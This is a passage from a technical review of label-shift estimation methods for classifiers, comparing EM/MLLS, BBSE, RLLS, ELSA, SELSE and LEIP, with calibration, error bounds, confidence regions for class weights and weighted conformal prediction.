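The reason is their Lemma A. If nothing has shifted and the sample is unlimited, EM returns the source prevalence it was given if and only if that prevalence equals the average prediction. The proof follows from the first round, where the ratio q(y) / p_s(y) is 1, so the E step leaves every prediction unchanged and the M step returns the average prediction. EM has already converged if this average equals the starting value; otherwise the estimate moves, and EM estimates a shift that did not happen.

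The overconfident classifier's average prediction on the source is 14.4%. If we use that in place of 10%, EM also returns 14.4% on fresh source data, so the weight for positives is 1, as it should be when there is no shift. But on the real target, EM estimates 22.2%, which gives a weight of 1.54 instead of the true 2, so the classifier still needs to be calibrated.

The choice can greatly affect accuracy. Alexandari and colleagues tested both versions on photographs of the retina, graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 for diabetic retinopathy. They changed the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% and adjusted the classifier's predictions with EM's estimates. After temperature scaling with 500 labelled images, the version based on average predictions raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while the version based on label counts lowered it by 64.5 points. After BCTS, both versions raised accuracy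 by 3.8 points. They should give the same result in this case because BCTS makes the average predictions match the label counts.

### How accurate the weights were in 2020

Alexandari and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously compared EM with BBSE or with RLLS, the version of BBSE that shrinks the weights towards 1. They compared the methods on the retinal photographs, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. For both CIFAR sets they trained ten networks from different random starting points and held out 10,000 labelled training images. They drew n of these held-out images to fit the calibration and estimate the source prevalences and confusion matrices, and another n images from the test set to form the shifted target. Ten trials per network gave 100 experiments for each setting.

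The shifts on CIFAR-100 and most of those on CIFAR-10 were Dirichlet shifts, where a smaller alpha means a larger shift. On the retinal photographs, Alexandari and colleagues changed the share of healthy eyes and kept the relative proportions of the disease grades fixed. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights.

| Data and shift | EM, uncalibrated | EM, temperature scaling | EM, BCTS | Soft BBSE, uncalibrated | Soft RLLS, BCTS |
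|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1, n = 8,000 | 0.00795 | 0.00693 | 0.00022 | 0.00092 | 0.00093 |
| CIFAR-10, alpha 10, n = 8,000 | 0.00060 | 0.00058 | 0.00047 | 0.00047 | 0.00048 |
| CIFAR-100, alpha 0.1, n = 10,000 | 1.716 | 0.305 | 0.116 | 0.443 | 0.236 |
| CIFAR-100, alpha 10, n = 10,000 | 0.363 | 0.139 | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.073 |
| Retina, 50% healthy, n = 1,500 | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.434 | 0.423 |
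| Retina, 90% healthy, n = 1,500 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

The square roots of the errors in the first row give a typical error per weight of about 0.09 for uncalibrated EM, 0.03 for soft BBSE and 0.015 for EM with BCTS. Calibration therefore took EM from clearly worse than BBSE to clearly better, using the same held-out labels as the confusion matrix. BCTS did not improve BBSE in this setting (its squared error was 0.00104 afterwards). Garg and colleagues attribute EM's advantage to information that is lost in the confusion matrix.

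Temperature scaling sometimes helped more. On MNIST, when one digit made up 90% of the target and n was 8,000, it reduced EM's error from 0.00316 to 0.00085, while BCTS reduced it to 0.00028.

The advantage of EM with BCTS shrinks or disappears when the shift is small. On CIFAR-10 at alpha 10, it ties with soft BBSE. On CIFAR-100 at alpha 10, it is ahead of soft RLLS with 7,000 images, with an error of 0.092 against 0.109, but RLLS is more accurate with 10,000. Between those sample sizes, the error of RLLS fell by a third while EM's barely changed. This suggests that EM's remaining error came mostly from miscalibration that BCTS can't fix, which more target data would not reduce. RLLS also has an advantage under a mild shift because the true weights are close to 1.

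On the retinal photographs with 50% healthy eyes, BCTS made almost no difference, and with only 500 labelled images it made EM slightly worse (0.402 with BCTS, 0.351 without calibration). A sample of that size has only about 135 diseased eyes across four grades, which may be too few to fit a reliable bias term for each grade. EM was more accurate here than BBSE or RLLS even without calibration, so there are also exceptions to the rule that uncalibrated EM does worse. All of these tests resampled whole classes, which guarantees label shift.

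EM with BCTS remains a standard point of comparison in 2026, but Zhang and colleagues report that their method, LEIP, was consistently more accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under several kinds of calibration and sizes of shift. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the cases about which the classifier is most confident. It then takes the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, adjusts each case's probabilities to the proportions counted so far, as in the E step, and adds the most probable class to the count. Because LEIP never averages probabilities, the right class must have the highest probability after the adjustment, but the exact percentages don't have to be correct. However, unlike BBSE, LEIP assumes a fairly accurate classifier.

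## What did Garg et al. show about how the two methods are related?

Garg and colleagues showed that BBSE and MLLS both replace each input with a summary, then look for the weights that make the summaries of the reweighted source data match those of the target data. BBSE uses a much coarser summary. Garg and colleagues argue that MLLS usually gives more accurate weights because of this difference, not because it uses a likelihood.

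### The common framework

Let z be any summary computed from the input x, such as the predicted class. Label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed, so it also keeps p(z|y) fixed. For a candidate set of weights w, the reweighted source produces each summary with probability

p_w(z) = Σ_y p_s(z, y) w(y)

At the true weights, p_w(z) equals the target's p_t(z) for every value of z. Labelled source data provide p_s(z, y), and unlabelled target data provide p_t(z). Designing an estimator therefore means choosing which summary to use and how to measure the mismatch between p_w and p_t.

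In hard BBSE, the summary is the predicted class. With k classes, this gives k equations in k unknown weights, which BBSE solves directly. In soft BBSE, the summary is a class drawn at random according to the predicted probabilities, so an input with a 45% chance of being positive counts as "positive" 45% of the time. In MLLS, the summary is the whole vector of calibrated probabilities, f(x). This vector can take infinitely many values, and no finite sample will match all of them exactly, so MLLS picks the weights that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p_t and p_w. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same.

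The framework also lets us interpret building a confusion matrix as a coarse form of calibration. A predictor that groups inputs in any way and outputs the true class frequencies of each input's group is always calibrated, however crude the groups are. In the running example, 47.1% of flagged source cases and 2.4% of unflagged ones are positive, so a model that assigns each case its group's rate is perfectly calibrated. Garg and colleagues call the method MLLS-CM when they feed these coarse probabilities into MLLS. The running example's MLLS estimate used this method.

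### When only one set of weights fits

Matching the summaries identifies the weights only if the classes' distributions p(z|y) are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. The four classes in a ring fail this condition when z is the predicted class, but a richer summary, such as the full vector of probabilities, might still satisfy it.

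Sometimes even the full input isn't enough to determine the target's class proportions, so no summary of it can be either. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023), in *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift*, give an example with three classes and an input that has only two possible values. The first value occurs in 1/5 of class A, 1/8 of class B and 2/3 of class C, and in 7/12 of the target. A target with 18% A, no B and 82% C fits these figures, but so does one with no A, 15% B and 85% C. With a finite number of classes, the proportions can be determined only if the input has at least as many possible values as there are classes.

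For a calibrated classifier, Garg and colleagues proved that linear independence of the distributions of f(x) is equivalent to having an invertible soft confusion matrix. The link is that calibration turns each entry of that matrix into an average of products of predicted probabilities:

C_ij = E_s[ f_i(x) f_j(x) ]

Such a matrix is not invertible only if some linear combination of the predicted probabilities, with coefficients not all zero, equals zero for every source input. When the classifier is calibrated, such a combination exists exactly when the class distributions are linearly dependent. MLLS with a calibrated classifier therefore needs the same invertibility condition as soft BBSE, in addition to calibration.

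### Why calibrated MLLS finds the true weights

Besides label shift, the consistency theorem requires that the classifier be canonically calibrated and that the distributions of f(x) in the different classes be linearly independent. The proof starts with the case of an unlimited target sample.

With z = f(x), canonical calibration makes the entries of f(x) equal to p_s(y|z), so f(x)·w equals p_w(z) / p_s(z). The MLLS objective then becomes

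E_t[ log f(x)·w ] = E_t[ log p_w(z) ] − E_t[ log p_s(z) ]

The last term does not depend on the weights, so maximising the expression is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p_t(z) and p_w(z). The true weights make this divergence zero, its lowest possible value. Any other maximiser would also have to make p_w(z) equal to p_t(z), but by linear independence no other weights do. The true weights are therefore the only maximiser.

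Garg and colleagues show that the family of candidate distributions is simple enough that the estimated distribution of f(x) approaches the true one as the target sample grows. Invertibility then guarantees that the estimated weights approach the true weights.

Under the theorem, a calibrated classifier is enough for MLLS to converge, even a crude one whose output f(x) differs from p_s(y|x), the best possible prediction for each input. A crude classifier does make the estimate noisier. Saerens and colleagues had made a stronger assumption when they derived MLLS, that the classifier outputs exactly p_s(y|x).

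### What happens without canonical calibration

Garg and colleagues illustrate the need for calibration with two classes whose inputs are single numbers. Class 0 follows a normal distribution with mean 1, class 1 one with mean −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally common in the source. The classifier predicts class 0 when x is at least zero and class 1 otherwise, and it states the same confidence c every time. It is right 84.1% of the time, so it is calibrated only if c is 0.841. (The paper's statement of the example swaps the classifier's two outputs, but the derivation in its appendix has them the right way round.)

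Suppose the classifier states a confidence of 0.95 and class 0 makes up 10% of the target. The share of target inputs with x at or above zero is 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.9 × 0.159, or 22.7%. MLLS takes the stated confidence at face value and looks for the prevalence q that would produce this share:

0.95 q + 0.05 (1 − q) = 0.227

The equation gives 19.7%, almost twice the true value. With the correct confidence of 0.841, it gives 10%. An underconfident classifier makes the estimate too low. At a stated confidence of 0.70, even a prevalence of 0% would imply that 30% of inputs lie above zero, so MLLS stops at 0%. More target data would not correct either estimate.

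If α is the true prevalence, the overestimate in this example is

q − α = (1 − 2α)(c − 0.841) / (2c − 1)

It grows with the size of the shift and is zero when α is 50%, as in the source. Unlike in the running example, overconfidence does no harm here without a shift, because it is symmetric and the average prediction is still 50%.

A second example shows that calibrating each class separately is not enough. Under this weaker requirement, 70% of the inputs given a 70% chance of being in class 1 are in class 1, and the same holds for every class and percentage. The example has three equally common classes and six equally common inputs. One input has predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and true probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The errors on different inputs cancel out for each class, but the full vectors of predicted probabilities are still wrong.

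In the target, the three classes make up 80%, 10% and 10%, so the true weights are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Garg and colleagues report that MLLS gives 2.506, 0.241 and 0.253, even with unlimited data. These figures seem to contain a numerical mistake, since they give a lower likelihood than the true weights. Solving the problem again from their table gives about 2.41, 0.25 and 0.34. The estimate still differs from the true weights, so their conclusion stands, but the error is smaller than they report. It mainly consists of underestimating the second class and overestimating the third.

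A classifier could therefore pass a calibration check on every class and still cause MLLS to produce a wrong estimate. Garg and colleagues use BCTS as a stand-in for canonical calibration in their experiments.

### Two sources of error

For a real classifier and a limited sample, Garg and colleagues bound the error of the estimated weights by a sum of two terms. Leaving out constants and some technical conditions, the bound is

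error ≤ (1/σ) × ( 1/√m + calibration error )

Here m is the number of target inputs. The first term comes from the limited target sample and halves when that sample quadruples. The second comes from miscalibration and does not depend on m. One part of it is the calibration error that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the chosen kind, such as the best temperature and biases for BCTS. The other is the error from fitting that adjustment on only n labelled cases, which shrinks as 1/√n. If the chosen kind of adjustment can remove all miscalibration, the whole bound shrinks as both samples grow.

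The factor σ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the negative Hessian, where the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. If σ is small, the weights can change in some direction while the likelihood hardly changes, so a little noise or miscalibration can move the maximum a long way. Merging different probability vectors into one value flattens the peak or leaves it unchanged, which is how the theory explains why a coarse summary can make the estimate less accurate.

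The two-normal example shows how much precision is lost when the classifier outputs a single confidence. Replacing that output with the exact probability for each x makes the likelihood peak more sharply. The curvature is 1.2 times as large when class 0 makes up half of the target, 1.7 times at 10%, and 4.7 times at 1%. In large samples, the squared error is smaller by the same factor. A count of predicted classes treats an input slightly above zero the same as an input of 3. The ratio grows because, when class 0 is rare, most inputs slightly above zero belong to class 1, while an input of 3 is still very likely to belong to class 0.

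### The experiments

Garg and colleagues compared MLLS, BBSE, RLLS and MLLS-CM on the two-normal data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The source classes were equally common, and each setting used 100 simulated data sets. They first varied the size of the shift, by changing the share of one class in the two-normal data (1,000 target cases) and by using Dirichlet shifts on the images (5,000 target cases). They also varied the target sample size under severe shifts, where one class made up 1% of the two-normal target data and the Dirichlet alpha for the images was 0.1. On the images, they used the same held-out labelled data to fit BCTS for MLLS and the confusion matrices for the other methods.

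MLLS had the lowest squared error on all three data sets. Its error was 2 to 10 times lower than the other methods', with the largest advantage under severe shifts. MLLS-CM performed about as well as BBSE in every setting.

The two-normal results are a best case for MLLS because Garg and colleagues gave it the exact probabilities, which removed all calibration error. On the images, it needed BCTS to calibrate the classifier's probabilities. MLLS's advantage under small shifts is also less certain than these results suggest, because Alexandari and colleagues found that EM with BCTS performed about as well as soft BBSE on CIFAR-10 at alpha 10.

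In another experiment on the two-normal data, Garg and colleagues sorted the exact probabilities into equal-sized bins and replaced each probability with its bin's average. Binned predictions remain calibrated, so the number of bins affects only their level of detail. With more bins, σ rose and the squared error fell. With MLLS-CM, σ was 0.195, clearly lower than with four or more bins.

### Does lost information explain the gap?

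Garg and colleagues conclude from the similar results of MLLS-CM and BBSE that the likelihood objective is not what makes MLLS better. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods must often agree. If both use the same hard confusion matrix, BBSE's weights reproduce the target's prediction shares exactly, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence that MLLS-CM minimises is zero at those weights. MLLS-CM must then return the same weights, provided none is negative. The experiment shows that the objective hardly matters when the summary of the classifier's output can take only as many values as there are classes. It can't show whether the objective matters with a more detailed summary, where no set of weights fits perfectly and the two objectives could give different weights.

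The binning experiment is better evidence because it changes only the amount of detail, keeping the objective and the calibration the same, and the error changes as the theory predicts. But it used one artificial problem with known probabilities. Garg and colleagues warn that with real data, more bins could worsen calibration because each bin would contain fewer labelled cases.

There is also a more basic difficulty with separating the objective from the information. At its maximum, MLLS satisfies the following equation for every class j with a positive weight:

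E_t[ f_j(x) / (f(x)·w) ] = p_s(j)

This equation also matches averages, as soft BBSE does, but it averages f_j(x) / (f(x)·w) instead of f_j(x). If the classifier is calibrated, the right-hand side is the reweighted source average of the same function. Maximizing the likelihood is therefore one way to choose which function of the probabilities to average, and a good choice keeps information that is lost by averaging the probabilities themselves. So Garg and colleagues seem right that BBSE loses useful information.

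The equation also shows where MLLS relies on calibration. BBSE measures the source side of its equations from labelled cases, while MLLS fills in p_s(j), assuming the probabilities are calibrated. A third option is to use a function like the one in MLLS but measure its source average from the labels, as several later estimators do.

### Choosing the best function to average

The ratio estimator for two classes gives the right prevalence for any function g whose average differs between positives and negatives. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, asks which g makes the estimate least noisy in large samples. The answer is

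g(x) = [ p(x|positive) − p(x|negative) ] / p_γ(x)

where p_γ is a mixture of the two classes with a share γ of positives. If labelled source data are unlimited, γ is the target prevalence, and g is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the prevalence. With less source data, γ also takes account of noise in the source averages. In the running example, with a source prevalence of 10%, a target prevalence of 20% and equal sample sizes, γ is about 28%.

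The formula contains unknown quantities, so Chow's method, SELSE, estimates g. It splits the data in two and uses one half to make a rough estimate of the prevalence and then learn an approximation of g. It uses the other half to compute the averages for the ratio formula, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. For more than two classes, it learns one function for each class except a reference class.

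Chow proves that SELSE is semiparametrically efficient. This means that SELSE estimates the class proportions without assuming a particular form for p(x|y), and that no method in a broad family, which includes BBSE-type methods and MLLS, has a smaller variance in large samples. The proof assumes that the classes overlap to some extent and that the functions SELSE searches through include the true g. In Chow's experiments, SELSE was competitive with existing methods and often better, especially when target cases far outnumbered labelled ones. SELSE is less convenient, however, because it has to learn a new function from the inputs, whereas BBSE and MLLS can reuse any existing classifier.

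Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, keep the existing classifier. Their method, Efficient Label Shift Adaptation, matches averages of

h_j(x) = [ f_j(x) − f_k(x) ] / [ E_s(w²|x)/π + E_s(w|x)/(1 − π) ]

for every class j except the last, k. Here π is the source's share of all the cases, and E_s(w|x) and E_s(w²|x) are averages of the weights and of their squares under the classifier's probabilities for x. Without the denominator, the method would be essentially soft BBSE. The denominator reduces the influence of inputs that are more common in the target than in the source, much as division by f(x)·w does in MLLS. Since h depends on the unknown weights, ELSA can start with a guess, solve a linear system for new weights, and repeat until they settle.

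ELSA measures the source average of h from labelled cases, so wrong probabilities make the estimate noisier but don't bias it in large samples. Tian and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks as 1/√n and becomes normally distributed. They assume that the source and target samples grow in proportion and that the equations have a stable solution, a condition similar to invertibility in BBSE. They don't prove that the method has the smallest possible variance, although its name includes the word "efficient". They replaced a complicated numerator with the difference f_j(x) − f_k(x) and leave the search for the best function to future work.

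Tian and colleagues followed the set-up of Alexandari and colleagues, with 200 runs per setting. On MNIST at alpha 1, with 5,000 cases each from source and target, ELSA had a squared error of 0.00088, compared with 0.00157 for RLLS. On CIFAR-10 at alpha 1, with 4,000 cases from each, BCTS reduced the median error of MLLS from 0.0020 to about 0.0007, and uncalibrated ELSA performed about as well as the best calibrated MLLS. On CIFAR-100, ELSA did no better than the other methods with 1,500 cases, but it did better than uncalibrated MLLS, BBSE and RLLS with larger samples.

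These results support the view that the likelihood itself is not essential. ELSA uses the same classifier outputs as soft BBSE and solves just as few equations, but it matches calibrated MLLS because it uses a better function.

Tian and colleagues also stress that ELSA is fast. On a laptop, with 10,000 cases from each distribution, it took less than 2.5 seconds. MLLS took about 10 seconds with BCTS and over 20 with vector scaling, a calibration method that gives each class its own scale and bias. Most users would hardly notice the difference. Even someone who repeats the estimate every day needs to calibrate the classifier only once, because calibration uses only source data.

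### Doing without the weights

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023) instead estimate a target quantity directly, such as the average outcome, and need only a guess at the weights. They use a function b(x) whose average within each class equals the label y. Under label shift, the average of b over the target then equals the target average of y, whatever the weights are. In the running example, b is 1.286 for a flagged case and −0.143 for an unflagged one. These values average 1 among positives and 0 among negatives, and their target average is 0.24 × 1.286 − 0.76 × 0.143, or 20%. With two classes and a fixed classifier, this is BBSE's formula written differently.

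The choice of b depends partly on the guess at the weights. A bad guess makes the estimate noisier but not systematically wrong. The method also handles continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, which have no confusion matrix. In that case, it finds b by solving an integral equation and assumes that the inputs carry enough information to distinguish between outcomes.

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, start with the guess, use the earlier procedure to estimate the weights, and then run the procedure again with this estimate as input. The final estimate of the target quantity has the smallest large-sample variance among well-behaved estimators. A further round would make the estimate of the weights efficient too.

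### LEIP

LEIP, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, counts classes instead of matching distributions, and adjusts the less confident predictions as it goes. It decides how many cases to count without adjustment from the classifier's recall on labelled data (the share of each class that the classifier recognises). If the lowest recall is 85%, LEIP accepts the most confident 85% of predictions. At the end, it adjusts every case to the final proportions and counts the most probable classes again.

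This works only if the classifier is fairly accurate and highly confident about most cases. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the estimate converges to the truth, and in general it does not. In the two-normal example with exact probabilities, unlimited data and a true prevalence of 10%, the classifier is right 84.1% of the time on each class, so LEIP accepts the most confident 84.1% of predictions. After processing the remaining cases, it has counted 15.8% in class 0, and the final pass changes this to 8.6%. MLLS gives exactly 10%. Classifiers are much more accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so this bias is probably small there.

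Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on 50 simulated shifts per setting. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, in thousandths, with 2,500 labelled held-out cases for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for MNIST.

| Data and shift | Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 | None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| CIFAR-10, alpha 0.1 | BCTS | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10, alpha 10 | BCTS | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
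| MNIST, alpha 0.1 | Temperature scaling | 2.61 | 3.50 | 3.74 |
| MNIST, alpha 0.1 | BCTS | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| MNIST, alpha 10 | BCTS | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

LEIP beat EM in every setting with BCTS or vector scaling, sometimes by a wide margin. The results were mixed with other calibration methods or none, and EM was often ahead on MNIST. LEIP therefore benefits from calibration too. Zhang and colleagues did not include ELSA in the comparison, although Li and colleagues list it with BBSE, RLLS and MLLS as an existing way to estimate the weights.

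The method of turning estimated prevalences into weights sometimes mattered more than the choice between EM and LEIP. For the results in the table, the prevalences were divided by the average prediction on source data, as in Alexandari and colleagues' work. When Zhang and colleagues used the share of each label instead, the error of uncalibrated EM on MNIST at alpha 0.1, with 500 labelled cases, fell from 13.9 to 0.58 thousandths. Alexandari and colleagues found the opposite on the retinal photographs, where using label counts after temperature scaling gave very poor results.

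## How far can an estimate from a limited sample be trusted?

In the running example, a flag rate of 24% gives a target prevalence of 20%, but a limited sample gives only an approximate flag rate. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 target patients and knows exactly that its classifier flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives. The standard error of the flag rate is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000), or 1.35 percentage points. The formula for prevalence divides by 0.80 − 0.10, so the standard error of the prevalence estimate is 1.9 points, and its 95% margin is about plus or minus 4 points.

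A weak classifier that flags 30% of positives and 20% of negatives would flag 22% of the same target. The flag rate is about as precise as before, but the formula now divides by 0.10, so the margin grows to about 26 points. The hospital would need more than 41,000 target patients to bring the margin back below 4 points.

In practice, the hospital also has to estimate the error rates. With 1,000 labelled source patients, of whom 100 are positive, the stronger classifier's margin rises from 3.8 to 4.9 points. More target patients can't reduce it below 3.2 points, because the error from the labelled sample would remain.

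### The error bound for BBSE

Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that covers both samples and any number of classes. With n labelled source cases for the confusion matrix, m unlabelled target cases and k classes, it is

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²) × ( ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m )

Here ŵ is the list of estimated weights, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a list's entries, C is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The bound holds with probability very close to 1 if n is greater than 80 log n / σ².

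The part with n comes from errors in the confusion matrix. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of labelled cases halves the error. The factor ‖w‖² appears because the weights multiply the entries of the matrix, so an error in an entry for a class with a weight of 10 is multiplied by ten. With ten equally common source classes, ‖w‖² is 10 if nothing has shifted and 100 if the target contains only one class.

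The term with m comes from noise in the target's prediction shares. The factor k probably overstates this noise, because the proof bounds the error of each share separately and then adds the bounds. The expected squared error of all the shares together is at most 1/m, however many classes there are.

Classifier quality affects the error bound through σ. Lipton and colleagues note that for a perfect classifier σ equals the prevalence of the rarest source class. No classifier can exceed this value, because the matrix entries for each true class add up to that class's prevalence. A rare source class therefore limits how accurately the weights can be estimated, even with an excellent classifier. In the running example, σ can be at most 0.1. It is 0.077 for the stronger classifier and 0.012 for the weak one, so the weak classifier's error bound is 6.4 times as large. The margins calculated above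 differ by almost the same factor, 6.8.

When a class is rare, its prevalence is easier to estimate than its weight, which is its target prevalence divided by its source prevalence. If positives make up 10% of the source data, an error of 4 percentage points in their estimated target prevalence becomes an error of 0.4 in their weight, but only 0.04 in the weight of negatives.

The bound shows how the error scales, but it is far too loose to use as a margin of error. In the running example, it applies only with at least about 160,000 labelled cases. Even with that many in each sample, the constants in the proof allow an error of about 2.6, which is more than the true weight of 2. The bound also depends on the true weights, which are unknown. Garg and colleagues' bound for MLLS has a similar form, with an extra term for miscalibration.

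### RLLS: correcting only part of the way

Correcting with very noisy weight estimates can be worse than not correcting at all. RLLS, the method of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, limits the influence of these estimates in two steps. It expresses the weights as w = 1 + θ, so θ is zero when nothing has shifted. In the running example, θ is −0.11 for negatives and 1 for positives. BBSE's equation then becomes Cθ = b, where C is the confusion matrix and b is the change in prediction shares from source to target. Here the flagged share rises by 7 points and the unflagged share falls by 7.

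RLLS chooses the θ that minimises

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

The penalty Δ is meant to be an upper limit on the error in the estimated confusion matrix. Because the norms are not squared, the minimum is exactly BBSE's solution whenever Δ is below the smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. That singular value is also the matrix's distance from the nearest non-invertible one, so the penalty matters only when the matrix is so uncertain that the true one might not be invertible. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues avoided a squared penalty because it could shrink a large, genuine shift too much. In their experiments, setting Δ to only 1% of the actual matrix error gave better estimates than setting it to the full error, so they treat Δ as a setting to tune.

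The next step multiplies the estimate by a number λ between 0 and 1:

ŵ = 1 + λθ

With λ = 0.5, the weight for positives in the running example is 1.5 instead of 2, which corresponds to a prevalence of 15%.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' bound on the error in the estimated shift θ improves on the bound for BBSE. It requires no minimum number of labelled cases, it depends on the size of θ instead of the size of the weights, and its target term does not grow with the number of classes, k. They describe the gain as a factor of k. Some of this gain comes from a sharper proof rather than a better estimator, because the factor k can also be removed from BBSE's target term.

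They also derive a rule for λ. Leaving out logarithms, it says to use the full weights if

m ≥ 1 / [ θ_max² (σ − 1/√n)² ]

and no weights otherwise, where θ_max is the largest shift the user wants to guard against. The rule makes sense only if σ exceeds 1/√n. With 10,000 labelled cases and θ_max = 1, the stronger classifier in the running example needs about 220 target cases and the weak one about 235,000. A larger θ_max lowers the requirement, because ignoring a large shift costs more than using noisy weights.

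The rule never gives a λ between 0 and 1, but such values did best in part of an experiment on MNIST. Five of the ten digits each made up 1% of the 1,000 source images, and the target was balanced. With very few target images, the unweighted classifier was the most accurate. An intermediate λ was best with 10 to 500 target images, and the full weights were best above 1,000. The full weights became useful with fewer target images when the classifier behind the confusion matrix was better. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues explain that θ_max is only an upper limit, so partial weights can be sensible near the threshold.

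With 10,000 images in each sample, RLLS estimated the weights more accurately than BBSE, especially under large shifts, where its error was up to ten times smaller. However, comparing only these two methods can be misleading, because a classifier trained without weights sometimes outperformed those trained with either method's weights.

### Confidence regions for the weights

RLLS makes the estimate more cautious but doesn't measure how wrong it might be. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park and colleagues (2023) compute intervals for the weights that hold for finite samples. They first put a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact interval for a proportion, around every entry of the confusion matrix and every prediction share in the target. With k classes there are k(k + 1) such intervals, or 110 for ten classes. They allow each one a failure probability of only δ/[k(k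 + 1)], so that all of them are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

The algorithm then solves BBSE's equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, but with intervals in place of numbers. At each step, it computes the lower limit from the endpoints that make the result smallest and the upper limit from those that make it largest. Certain lower limits must stay positive, which they normally do if the classifier is accurate on every class. With a poor classifier or a small sample, the algorithm can stop without giving an interval.

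The intervals are wider than they need to be. Elimination uses the same matrix entry several times, and the calculation may take its highest value in one place and its lowest in another, although the entry has only one true value. Li and colleagues avoid this by asking directly which weights are compatible with the intervals. Writing C_low and C_high for the matrices of lower and upper limits, and μ_low and μ_high for the limits on the target's prediction shares, their region contains every w that satisfies

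C_high w ≥ μ_low, C_low w ≤ μ_high, w ≥ 0

The weights w are impossible if they give too few predictions of some class even with the largest possible matrix, or too many even with the smallest. Li and colleagues prove the converse: every w that passes these tests solves the equations for some matrix and some prediction shares within the intervals. To get a separate interval for each weight, they find its smallest and largest values among all w that pass. This takes two linear programs per class, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints that standard software solves quickly.

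Their two-class example shows the difference. The matrix entries lie between 0.3 and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 (first row), 0 and 0.1, and 0.4 and 0.6 (second row). The prediction shares lie between 0.6 and 0.7 and between 0.3 and 0.4. Working through both methods gives these limits:

| | Weight of class 1 | Weight of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 0.90 to 2.30 | 0.11 to 1.20 |
| Linear programs | 1.00 to 2.29 | 0.12 to 1.00 |

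The region itself fills about two thirds of the rectangle that the linear programs give, because some combinations of weights in the rectangle are impossible. For example, both weights can't be at their lower limits, since the classifier would then make too few predictions of either class. Li and colleagues prove that whenever Gaussian elimination gives an answer, the region lies inside the rectangle from the linear programs, which lies inside the one from elimination. All three contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

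The difference in interval length grows quickly with the number of classes. In simulations with 1,000 cases per class in each sample, with two classes, the intervals from elimination were typically 1.2 times as long as those from linear programming. With 200 or more classes, they were about 1,900 times as long. The linear programs took 1.7 seconds for 500 classes, compared with 0.26 seconds for elimination.

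The region is the smallest possible given the intervals used to build it, but it does not account for the requirement that the matrix entries sum to 1, as must the prediction shares. Adding these constraints could shrink the region, but might make it non-convex and therefore harder to compute. The guarantee also assumes label shift, so it does not cover errors from other kinds of drift, which more data cannot remove.

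### What uncertain weights do to prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each case instead of a single label. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true label, for example 90% of the time. The method scores how badly a label fits a case, for example by taking 1 minus the label's predicted probability. It computes this score for the true labels of held-out cases, finds the threshold that 90% of the scores fall below, and gives each new case the set of all labels that score below that threshold.

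If the class proportions change, a threshold that covers 90% of the source scores may not cover 90% of the target scores. Weighted conformal prediction, which Podkopaev and Ramdas adapted to label shift in 2021, corrects this by weighting each held-out case by its class weight. The 90% guarantee holds if the weights are correct.

Suppose a threshold in the running example excludes the true label for 30% of positives and 5% of negatives. At the target prevalence of 20%, it misses 10% of true labels, as intended. But with only 100 target patients, the 95% margin of error is 12 points even if the error rates are known, so the estimated prevalence could easily be 10%. The calculated miss rate would then be only 7.5%, and the method would tighten the threshold until that rate reached 10%. If this raised both classes' miss rates by a third, the sets would miss 13.3% of true labels at the true prevalence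 of 20%.

Li and colleagues show the problem in a simulation with 1,000 repetitions. With the true weights, coverage centred on 90%. With weights estimated from 100 source and 100 target cases, it fell significantly below 90%, although the estimated weights were right on average. On N24News, a collection of news articles with images in 24 classes, coverage with estimated weights also fell short under extreme shifts, where nearly all target cases belonged to one or two classes. These samples ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 cases.

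The shortfall is sometimes small. In another simulation by Li and colleagues, with five classes and a moderate shift, average coverage with estimated weights was 89.7% even with samples of 50. Overestimates and underestimates of the weights can partly cancel out over many repetitions, but this doesn't help someone with a single sample.

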